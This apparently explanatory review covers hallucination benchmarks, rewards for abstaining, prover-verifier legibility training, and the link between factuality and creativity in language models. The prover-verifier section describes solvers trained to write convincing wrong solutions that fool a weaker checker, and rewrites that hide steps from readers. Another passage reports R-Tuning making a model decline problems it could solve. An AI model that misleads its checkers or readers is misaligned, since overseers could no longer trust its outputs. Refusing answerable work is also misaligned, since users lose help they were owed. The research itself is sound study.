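On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points. Any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.04 puts the newer model ahead. A penalty of 0.04 suits a user who wants answers that are at least 4% likely to be right, and almost everybody would want more than that. But the newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 it still scores below a model that never answers.

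For the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and also measured how many right answers the newer model, which the paper calls GPT-5-mini, lost by abstaining. With no information about the scoring, it declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and told it to guess, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Abstaining had therefore lost the model about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided, a trade-off that most users would presumably accept.

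### Stating the penalty in the question

The researchers recommend stating the scoring rule in each test question, so that a model can guess only when appropriate. They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models then among the strongest. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The next table shows the effect of this check when the question didn't mention the scoring rule. The rates of wrong answers come from subtracting published scores, so rounding may shift them by a point.

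| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the check, all four models lost some right answers but avoided two to four times as many wrong ones. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for every model, but one who subtracts wrong answers from right ones would adopt it.

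Stating a penalty of 1 in the question improved the scores even without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Mistral-7B had not adjusted its answers when Gong and colleagues put an accuracy target in its prompt, so stronger models seem better at following such instructions. But even the stronger models don't follow them precisely. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

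Kalai and colleagues report that the check helps under every stated rule, including the one with no penalty. Under that rule, though, they used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the result doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

### The strongest models of late 2026

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that counts errors and abstentions separately. The original test had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, equal to the credit for a right answer, and an abstention scores 0.

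They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. A model that knows nearly everything but guesses at the rest can therefore have a high rate and still make few errors.

The table collects results from November 2025 to late 2026. Figures the company did not publish are calculated from the ones it did. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped the questions that had become too easy.

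| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | about −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about 57% |

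The leading models make far fewer errors than a year earlier, mainly because they know more, and they don't decline to answer more often. When Fable 5.2 can't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. About 87% of its full answers are right, so it would score 43 at a 75% confidence threshold but −29 at 90%. Someone who needs to be 90% sure therefore can't rely on every answer it gives.

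The penalty has also changed real rankings. In one 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). Later that year, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first for accuracy and GPT-6 Astra first for net score, by one point.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. It therefore answers fewer than one question in twenty wrongly, but its net score is no higher than 64, so it answers at most about 66% correctly. Compared with Fable 5.2, it gives at least 13 fewer right answers and at least about eight fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

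LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably can answer few of the questions and declines most of them. OpenAI had pointed out that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can simply say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge how likely each answer is to be right. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

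### Training a model to decline

Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiments can't show that scoring causes guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *TruthRL* by training the same models on the same questions with different rewards. Like Meta's online training for factuality, their method compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose training compares a group of the model's answers to the same question, and the group includes a wrong date and an "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, both get −1, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If abstaining earns 0 instead, "I don't know" scores higher than the wrong date, so the model learns to prefer it. When the group also includes a right answer, that answer scores highest, and abstention became rarer in such groups during training.

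The researchers trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory: reward 1 / −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory: reward 1 / 0 / −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
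| With retrieved documents: none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents: reward 1 / −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents: reward 1 / 0 / −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When training treated "I don't know" as an error, the model almost stopped saying it, which supports Kalai and colleagues' explanation, at least for rewards during training. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half. Compared with the original model, the model trained with this reward gave about one fewer right answer per hundred questions when answering from memory, and more right answers when given documents. The original model was therefore well short of the best trade-off it could reach between giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones.

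When answering from memory, the model trained to abstain gave 5.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the model trained with the other reward, and 42.8 fewer wrong ones. If the two trained models are otherwise equally capable, the one trained to abstain could have correctly answered about 12% of the additional questions it declined. With documents, the figure is 21%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other model tested, the same calculation gives 15% and 22%. These are rough estimates from totals, but they suggest that about four in five or more of the additional abstentions replaced an error.

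Other training can make a model decline many more questions that it could have answered. With an older method called R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question, then fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" wherever none was right. They tested the result on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems unlike anything in the training. The model declined 91.3% of them, although it had solved 83.0% before fine-tuning, so it had previously solved at least four fifths of the problems it declined. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so nearly all of that loss was due to R-Tuning itself.

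Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. An abstention reward of −0.5 makes answering worthwhile above 25% confidence, 0 above 50%, and 0.5 above 75%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with documents, and the model's points per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
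|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The paper recommends a reward of 0, which is best only under its chosen penalty of 1. A reward of 0.5 is better for a user to whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. As the reward rises, avoiding each wrong answer also means giving up more right ones. Going from −0.5 to 0 gave up 1.1 points of right answers to avoid 7.5 points of wrong ones, while going from 0 to 0.5 gave up 6.1 points to avoid only 3.6. The biography with twenty claims showed the same pattern, and GopherCite's threshold also discarded more good answers than bad ones on its easier questions.

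### Conflict on some examples and not others

R-Tuning's failure on mathematics shows what can happen when a model learns to decline questions but not when it should. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines the same problem in preference training and finds that truthfulness and helpfulness agree on most training examples and conflict only on a small subset. Earlier methods were designed as if the two goals either always agree or always conflict.

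Accuracy and helpfulness should conflict mainly when a model doesn't know the answer, since stating a known answer is both truthful and helpful. When the model doesn't know, a plausible invention can look more helpful than an admission of ignorance, so a preference for one goal works against the other.

The paper's method, CAMP, models where the goals conflict and adjusts the strength of training accordingly. It made models more truthful, and it balanced the two goals better than the methods it was compared with. FLAME had benefited from a similar idea, applying factual preferences only to prompts that needed facts. A uniform push towards caution therefore probably reduces helpfulness more than necessary. The size of the conflicting subset must depend on the questions, though, since everyday requests will expose fewer gaps in a model's knowledge than a list of obscure birthdays.

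### Whether users would accept it

One objection to reforming the tests is that developers also build models for customers, who may prefer a confident answer. A user notices every "I don't know" at once but may never discover that a birthday the model gave was wrong. Customers could therefore reward guessing even if every test penalised it.

The evidence on what users prefer is indirect. WildBench, the one test of the ten that gives some credit for abstaining, uses real user conversations and has a language model grade the replies. Kalai and colleagues point out that its grading instructions give 5 or 6 points out of 10 to a fair answer with factual errors, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help solve the problem, as "I don't know" probably wouldn't. Those scores come from instructions to the grading model, not from users' choices. Raters in the 2023 audit of search engines found the worst-supported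 answers the most useful, but the audit didn't include "I don't know" as an alternative. Neither result shows what people would choose after finding the errors.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states its penalty differs from everyday use. Their best reply to the objection is that one model could serve both users who want guesses and users who don't, as GPT-5-mini did when it guessed on request and otherwise held back. The developer would still have to choose a default for users who don't state a preference. A model can also give a partial answer. If it is unsure of the exact date of a birthday, it might still know that the birthday is in autumn, and saying so would help more than saying nothing, but a score with only three outcomes has no good category for such an answer.

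Some of the tests have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking. Another of the company's rankings, the Decision Index, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. The original exam gave no credit for abstaining.

The leading models have not become more likely to abstain as a result. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1's share of right answers was 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's, and its share of wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so its net score stayed level while its accuracy set a record. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the net score gave Anthropic no reason to prefer the more cautious Fable 5, and a ranking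 by accuracy favored Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would have scored about −4 and Fable 5 about −1.

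## OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment: correct solutions that are hard to follow

A test that counts only right answers does not reward a model for admitting ignorance or writing clearly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers to school mathematics problems. It solved more of them, but people under time pressure found its solutions harder to judge. The solutions had become less legible, meaning that readers could not follow them and check whether they were right as easily.

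Correctness in mathematics differs from factuality. The answer follows from the problem itself, so the model needs hardly any knowledge of the world, and a program can compare the result with a known solution. Missing facts therefore cannot explain the loss of clarity. The experiment is still relevant to factual answers, because there too training can damage any quality the score doesn't measure, and a correct answer is less useful to readers who can't tell that it is correct.

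### Training for the answer alone

For *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a model from the GPT-4 family that they had lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including solutions written by people. In one of their problems, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The original model worked out the father's age in two short lines, first calculating that Shawna is 9 and then that her father is 45.

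The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. Solving a problem several ways may well help a model find the answer, but it gives the reader more to check.

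### How the training game works

The prover-verifier game adds a reader to the training. A large model, the prover or solver, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier or checker, judges them. The checker in the main experiment had used about a thousandth of the solver's computing power in pretraining. It stands in for a person who could not solve the problem as well as the solver but might follow a clear solution. Each round has four steps:

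1. The solver writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. The researchers train the checker on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to score the right one higher.
3. They train the solver to write solutions that are both correct and convincing to the checker.
4. They also train the solver to write convincing wrong solutions on request, and add these to the checker's training data for the next round, so that the same tricks stop working.

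The reward in step 3 compares each solution with others to the same problem. Write V for the checker's score and A for the average score in the group. A right solution that scores above average earns V − A, and a wrong one loses the same amount. Any solution that scores at or below average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. For example:

| Solution | V − A | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
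| Wrong but convincing | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 |

In this example, a correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than an incorrect but convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this design because a reward that put correctness first made training less stable. They suspect that when correctness came first, correct and incorrect solutions soon took on different styles, so the checker could judge by style and learned little about correctness.

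The size of the checker also mattered. When the checker was a tenth as large, the solver filled its solutions with empty phrases and gave the age of Shawna's father as "385 dollars". When the checker was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers did not tune the training separately for these sizes, so better settings might have helped.

### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

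To measure legibility, the researchers asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with at most 45 seconds for each. They did not allow calculators or scratch paper, and they told participants to judge the whole solution and overlook awkward language. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

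According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions optimised for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. They also took longer to judge the optimised solutions correctly. Since guessing is wrong half the time, their error rate on the less optimised solutions was presumably about a quarter or less. When the solver was trained with the prover-verifier game, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

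The time limit probably accounts for part of the difference. Long solutions take longer to read, and people with ten minutes and a pencil might have checked the correctness-only model's solutions much better. They would still have needed more time, as people did when checking reworded citations. The study also left out problems on which a model's solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. The loss of legibility was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, so across all problems it may have been smaller than the study suggests.

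### The size of the legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model gives up to make its solutions easier to check. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that OpenAI's solver reached 80% accuracy after training for correctness alone and 60% after the game. OpenAI says the game kept half the gain in accuracy, which implies that the model solved about 40% of problems before training.

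| Training | Problems solved | How well people judged the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 40% | Well |
| Correctness only | about 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Prover-verifier game | about 60% | About as well as the original |

The model trained with the game was about 20 percentage points less accurate than the correctness-only model, a loss equal to a quarter of the problems that the correctness-only model could solve. But it was about 20 points more accurate than the original model, and its solutions were no harder to judge than the original model's.

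There are several reasons to think that better training could reduce the legibility tax. The reward prioritised convincing the checker over being correct. One model played both the honest and the misleading role, which may be why its accuracy in the honest role fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, although they knew of no principled way to choose when.

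The trade-off between correctness and clarity arose mainly because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to explain it. People usually work on scratch paper and then write up the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggest splitting these steps between two models, and say their experiment may overstate the trade-off because it used one model for both.

The figures are also old, and the problems were easy even in 2024. Models that can now prove research-level theorems would presumably lose little accuracy on school problems, so a similar experiment today would need much harder problems.

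### A second model that rewrites the solution

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach in February 2026. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, called a translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a clearer version. They trained the translator in another prover-verifier game, but it has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, instead of finding the right one itself.

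The solver and translator were both based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, a weak model from 2023, and the checker had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

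Adding the translator lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, while the ordinary game lowered it by nearly 35. The 35-point drop probably exaggerates the advantage of using two models. In OpenAI's experiment, the ordinary game kept half of the gain from correctness training, but in Kim and Lee's version it kept only about a quarter. Kim and Lee changed several details of the training and ended it after four rounds. They also acknowledge that their single model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may have been another main cause of its poor accuracy.

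The two-model system's near-perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it seems. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator only has to copy a number, which it did 99.8% of the time.

It is much less certain that the rewritten solutions are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the translator's text became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that the misleading version needed more training to fool the checker in the second round than in the first. With a 0.5-billion-parameter checker, they saw little improvement in legibility.

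### What a clear rewrite can hide

Kim and Lee call a rewrite faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, whatever the steps in between. In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. Before training, the translator's version was wordy but included the addition. After eight rounds, its version was much shorter but left out the addition, going straight from 126 to a final answer of 168. A reader who followed the steps would reasonably think that the answer was wrong.

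A missing step matters more when the solver has made a mistake, as it did on 43% of the problems. The translator then has to write a clear argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their mathematical proof that the honest translator then has the same task as the misleading one. An ideal checker would reject both arguments, but a real one will miss some errors.

The reward does not fully prevent this. Even when the solver is wrong, training favours a rewrite that is somewhat more convincing than average. A rewrite that convinces the checker more than average loses points in proportion to how convincing it is, up to about 1.7 in a group of four, while one that convinces it less than average loses 2.

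*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which written reasoning must reflect the information the model relied on to reach its answer. It suggests changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. A similar test, which Kim and Lee did not try, would suit a translator. Researchers could put an error into the solver's working and check whether the rewrite shows the error, corrects it or leaves it out.

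This worry matters less in mathematics. If every step of a rewritten solution is present and valid, the answer is right, however the solver found it. The translator only needs to include every step, and a careful reader can check that it has. Separating solving from rewriting can therefore remove most of the legibility tax in mathematics, though it requires running a second model. The argument is weaker for factual answers. No chain of reasoning can prove a date of birth, so the reader depends on an honest account of where the date came from and the model's confidence in it. If the rewrite drops a "probably" from the original, the text becomes clearer but less accurate.

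*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to such texts. The participants, who were high-school graduates, saw problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Most could not solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

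| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Full reasoning and one-sided arguments both raised people's acceptance of right answers much more than their acceptance of wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues' conclusion that they persuade people without informing them seems too strong. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Still, the summaries, the closest to a rewritten solution, hardly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nobody had trained a model to make these summaries checkable, so the study does not test Kim and Lee's method. But it suggests that readable text isn't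 enough, and that a translator might help readers more if it also pointed out the weakest step.

### Clarity in newer models

OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 also drew complaints that its writing was hard to read. Asked about them in January 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, which would make the loss of clarity a result of the company's priorities rather than of a conflict between reasoning and good writing.

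In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of the reasoning and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker ones (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked second to last for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so an accurate model can also produce reasoning that weaker models can follow. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, which may help a small model more than a human reader, and the study did not test human readers.

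Ordinary preference training would probably not make reasoning more useful in this way. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with three reward models and found that, among correct solutions, the scores were almost unrelated to usefulness. As with citations, developers would have to measure legibility and reward it separately.

The same problem occurs in research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by a model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and many readers found them hard to follow. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, 2026) compares 135 of them with human papers from leading journals in the same fields. It looks for gaps, where a group of words has appeared together in pairs, such as "odd" with "square", "square" with "remainder" and "odd" with "remainder", but no sentence has yet contained all of them. A text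 is simpler on this measure if it has fewer gaps and closes them sooner. The human paper was simpler in 126 of the 135 comparisons.

This is only indirect evidence about legibility, since Kapulkin and Kershaw did not ask anyone to read the papers, and they say differences in writing style could explain the result. In another of their experiments, which compared 48 open models, the more capable models tended to have simpler reasoning on the same measure. This suggests that ability and clarity do not generally conflict.

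The structure of the proofs may also make them harder to read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs relied on results from further back than human proofs did, at an average distance of 111 compared with 86. AI proofs also tended to use explicit sequences of operations where a human might use a more general theorem. The paper suggests training models on human proofs or rewarding them for using established results, but it is not yet known whether either would work.

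Some mathematicians and computer scientists doubt that correctness is enough, even when a computer has verified it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that too many dense proofs use up the attention this requires. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) also criticises proofs that nobody understands, but warns that too much polish can leave a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". A translator trained only to satisfy a checker could produce such text too, because a checker can accept a proof whether or not people could learn from it.

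## Creative writing: does reducing false claims reduce invention?

Short stories are full of statements that aren't true, and readers want them there, so a model that learns to avoid false claims might become worse at fiction. Its fiction might also suffer because models tend to make fewer factual errors when they stick to the most probable words, and text made only of probable words soon becomes repetitive.

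In principle, accuracy and invention need not conflict, because people who ask for a story know it will be made up. The request shows that invention is welcome, as would a novelist's choice of a low accuracy target in a system that lets users set one. In practice, models may or may not distinguish fiction from false claims.

The answer depends partly on how researchers measure creativity, and every common measure can rise without any improvement in the writing.

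| Measure | What it captures | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How many different word sequences appear | Rewording the same idea |
| Semantic diversity | How far apart in meaning several answers to one prompt are | Wrong or irrelevant answers |
| Surprise | How far apart in meaning a story's consecutive sentences are | Incoherent jumps |
| Judge's rating | Which text a person or model prefers | A familiar style |

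### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule picks the word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability reaches p, often 0.9.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" could still lead to a true statement, but a model that then picks "a Lutheran minister" has invented a fact. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the pool of words as the sentence goes on:

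p for word t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

λ controls how fast the pool shrinks, and ω sets its minimum size. The threshold resets to p at the start of each sentence. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the model draws the first word of a sentence from the top 90% of the probability, the sixth from the top 53%, and the twelfth and all later words from the top 30%.

The test used a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had been trained only to continue text. The error rate is the share of names, dates and similar items that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Diversity is the number of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt, relative to the length of those continuations.

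| Rule | Error rate | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

With ω at 0.3, the new rule removed about four fifths of the errors that nucleus sampling had added and kept more than half of nucleus sampling's diversity. It also made fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity, so some of the added errors came from spreading randomness evenly over the sentence.

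Knowledge made a larger difference. With ordinary nucleus sampling, the error rate fell from 63.7% for a model with 126 million parameters to 33.3% for one with 530 billion, while diversity stayed at 0.90. Even with random sampling, the largest model made fewer errors than the 1.3-billion-parameter model did with greedy decoding. Further training on Wikipedia, combined with the new sampling rule, cut the largest model's error rate to 14.5%, but its diversity fell to 0.33. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign of a real trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

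Some of the lost diversity may have been worthless, though. If ten continuations name ten different screenwriters for the same film, they score well for diversity, but most of them are wrong. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate useful diversity from this kind. A model may be uncertain because it lacks a fact, such as who wrote a film, or because the next sentence could reasonably begin in many ways. Larger models are more certain in the first case but not in the second. The researchers used this pattern to train a tiny model that predicts how uncertain an ideal model would be, and they reduced randomness only where the real model was more uncertain than that.

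On Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this method produced more factual text than nucleus sampling at equal diversity, and more diverse text at equal factuality. Human raters preferred its continuations overall in 29.5% of comparisons and those from nucleus sampling in 17%, with the rest tied. They rated its continuations more factual in 26% of comparisons and those from nucleus sampling in 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

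Randomness seems to affect factuality less in fine-tuned models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) raised the temperature of several fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B from 0.1 to 1.0, which gives less probable words a better chance of being chosen. Answers became more diverse with no decline in factuality. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes models so confident in their first choice that temperature has little effect on accuracy. Another model judged factuality and agreed with human experts 78% of the time, so it could have missed a small decline.

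### Three methods of reducing hallucination

Choosing safer words is only one way to reduce false claims. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied three others to open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

- In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft, answers them and then revises.
- Contrasting of layers uses the fact that a model processes text in a series of layers, each of which can supply its own prediction of the next word. The method subtracts an early layer's prediction from the last layer's, which favours words that became more probable along the way.
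- Retrieval adds documents from an outside source to the prompt.

The researchers distinguished convergent creativity, which means solving a problem correctly within its constraints, from divergent creativity, which means producing different ideas. They measured divergent creativity in programming as the share of a solution's techniques that did not appear in a collection of human solutions, and in stories as lexical diversity. The table shows changes in divergent creativity relative to each model's normal score.

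| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Mostly +2% to +4%, up to +12.5% for the smallest model | +2% to +8% |
| Contrasting of layers | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | −2% to −8% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, no clear direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed with any of the three methods. Banerjee and colleagues had expected all of them to suppress creativity, but chain of verification increased it in most models. They suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider alternatives, as it can for people. The second attempt might help for other reasons, and they did not test which part of the procedure caused the increase.

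The experiment is weaker evidence about a trade-off than its title suggests, because it measured creativity but not whether the methods reduced false claims in these models. Most of the changes are also small. The programming measure gives credit for an unusual technique even if the program fails. Retrieval was unlikely to help because the problems were written as short stories and the documents were technical tutorials. The safest conclusion is that methods with the same purpose can affect variety in different ways, so a loss of variety under one method is little evidence about the effect of improving accuracy in general.

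The researchers also investigated why contrasting layers reduced diversity. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would produce a divergent solution. The classifiers were most accurate on early layers, which are the layers whose predictions the method subtracts. When the researchers instead amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without reducing convergent creativity. They did not check whether the change made factual answers worse.

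### Removing the parts that support storytelling

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* does include that check. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They divided each model into attention heads, which carry information between words, and quarters of the larger blocks that process each word separately. They "removed" a component by replacing its output with its average output, so that it no longer responded to the particular text.

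The researchers removed each component in turn while the model wrote stories, and ranked the components by how much creativity fell. One set of stories had to use three given words, such as petrol, diesel and pump, and the researchers scored these for surprise. GPT-4 judged the other set. The ten components whose removal reduced creativity most formed each model's "creativity-critical" set.

The researchers then removed these components one at a time, along with 200 randomly chosen components for comparison, while the model answered 2,000 trivia questions and 2,000 search queries. Removing several of the creativity-critical components improved accuracy far more than removing the random ones did. Without one of them, Llama correctly named Jane Horrocks, instead of Kate Moss, as the actress who played Bubble in *Absolutely Fabulous*. The answers did not become noticeably shorter, and the models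 predicted ordinary text about as well as before, so general damage does not explain the result.

In a second experiment, they changed the model's overall activity rather than its components. They asked for 50 pairs of stories, each with one creative and one straightforward story, and took the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds as a "creativity direction". They then added or subtracted different amounts of this direction while the model ran.

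Subtracting the largest amount of the direction raised trivia accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% in one model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in the other, and made their stories about a quarter less surprising. Adding the same amount lowered accuracy to 44.0% and 33.8%, and made the stories 12% and 5% more surprising. Adding the direction also raised scores in three of four tests of divergent thinking, which included listing unusual uses for common objects.

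Finally, the researchers constructed a "hallucination direction" from the difference between wrong and right answers to trivia questions. They compared it with the creativity direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. A control comparison between the creativity direction and one for positive and negative film reviews gave −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama.

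### Is the trade-off structural?

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural property of how current models represent and generate text. Their experiments are good evidence that some of the same mechanisms affect both stories and factual errors in these two models, but they do not show that a model must lose creative ability to gain factual accuracy, or the reverse.

The component results suggest that invention and false claims are partly separate. The paper reports only those of the ten components whose removal improved accuracy more than the random control did. Its examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen, which suggests that about half met this standard. The others also mattered to stories, but removing them did not improve accuracy beyond the control.

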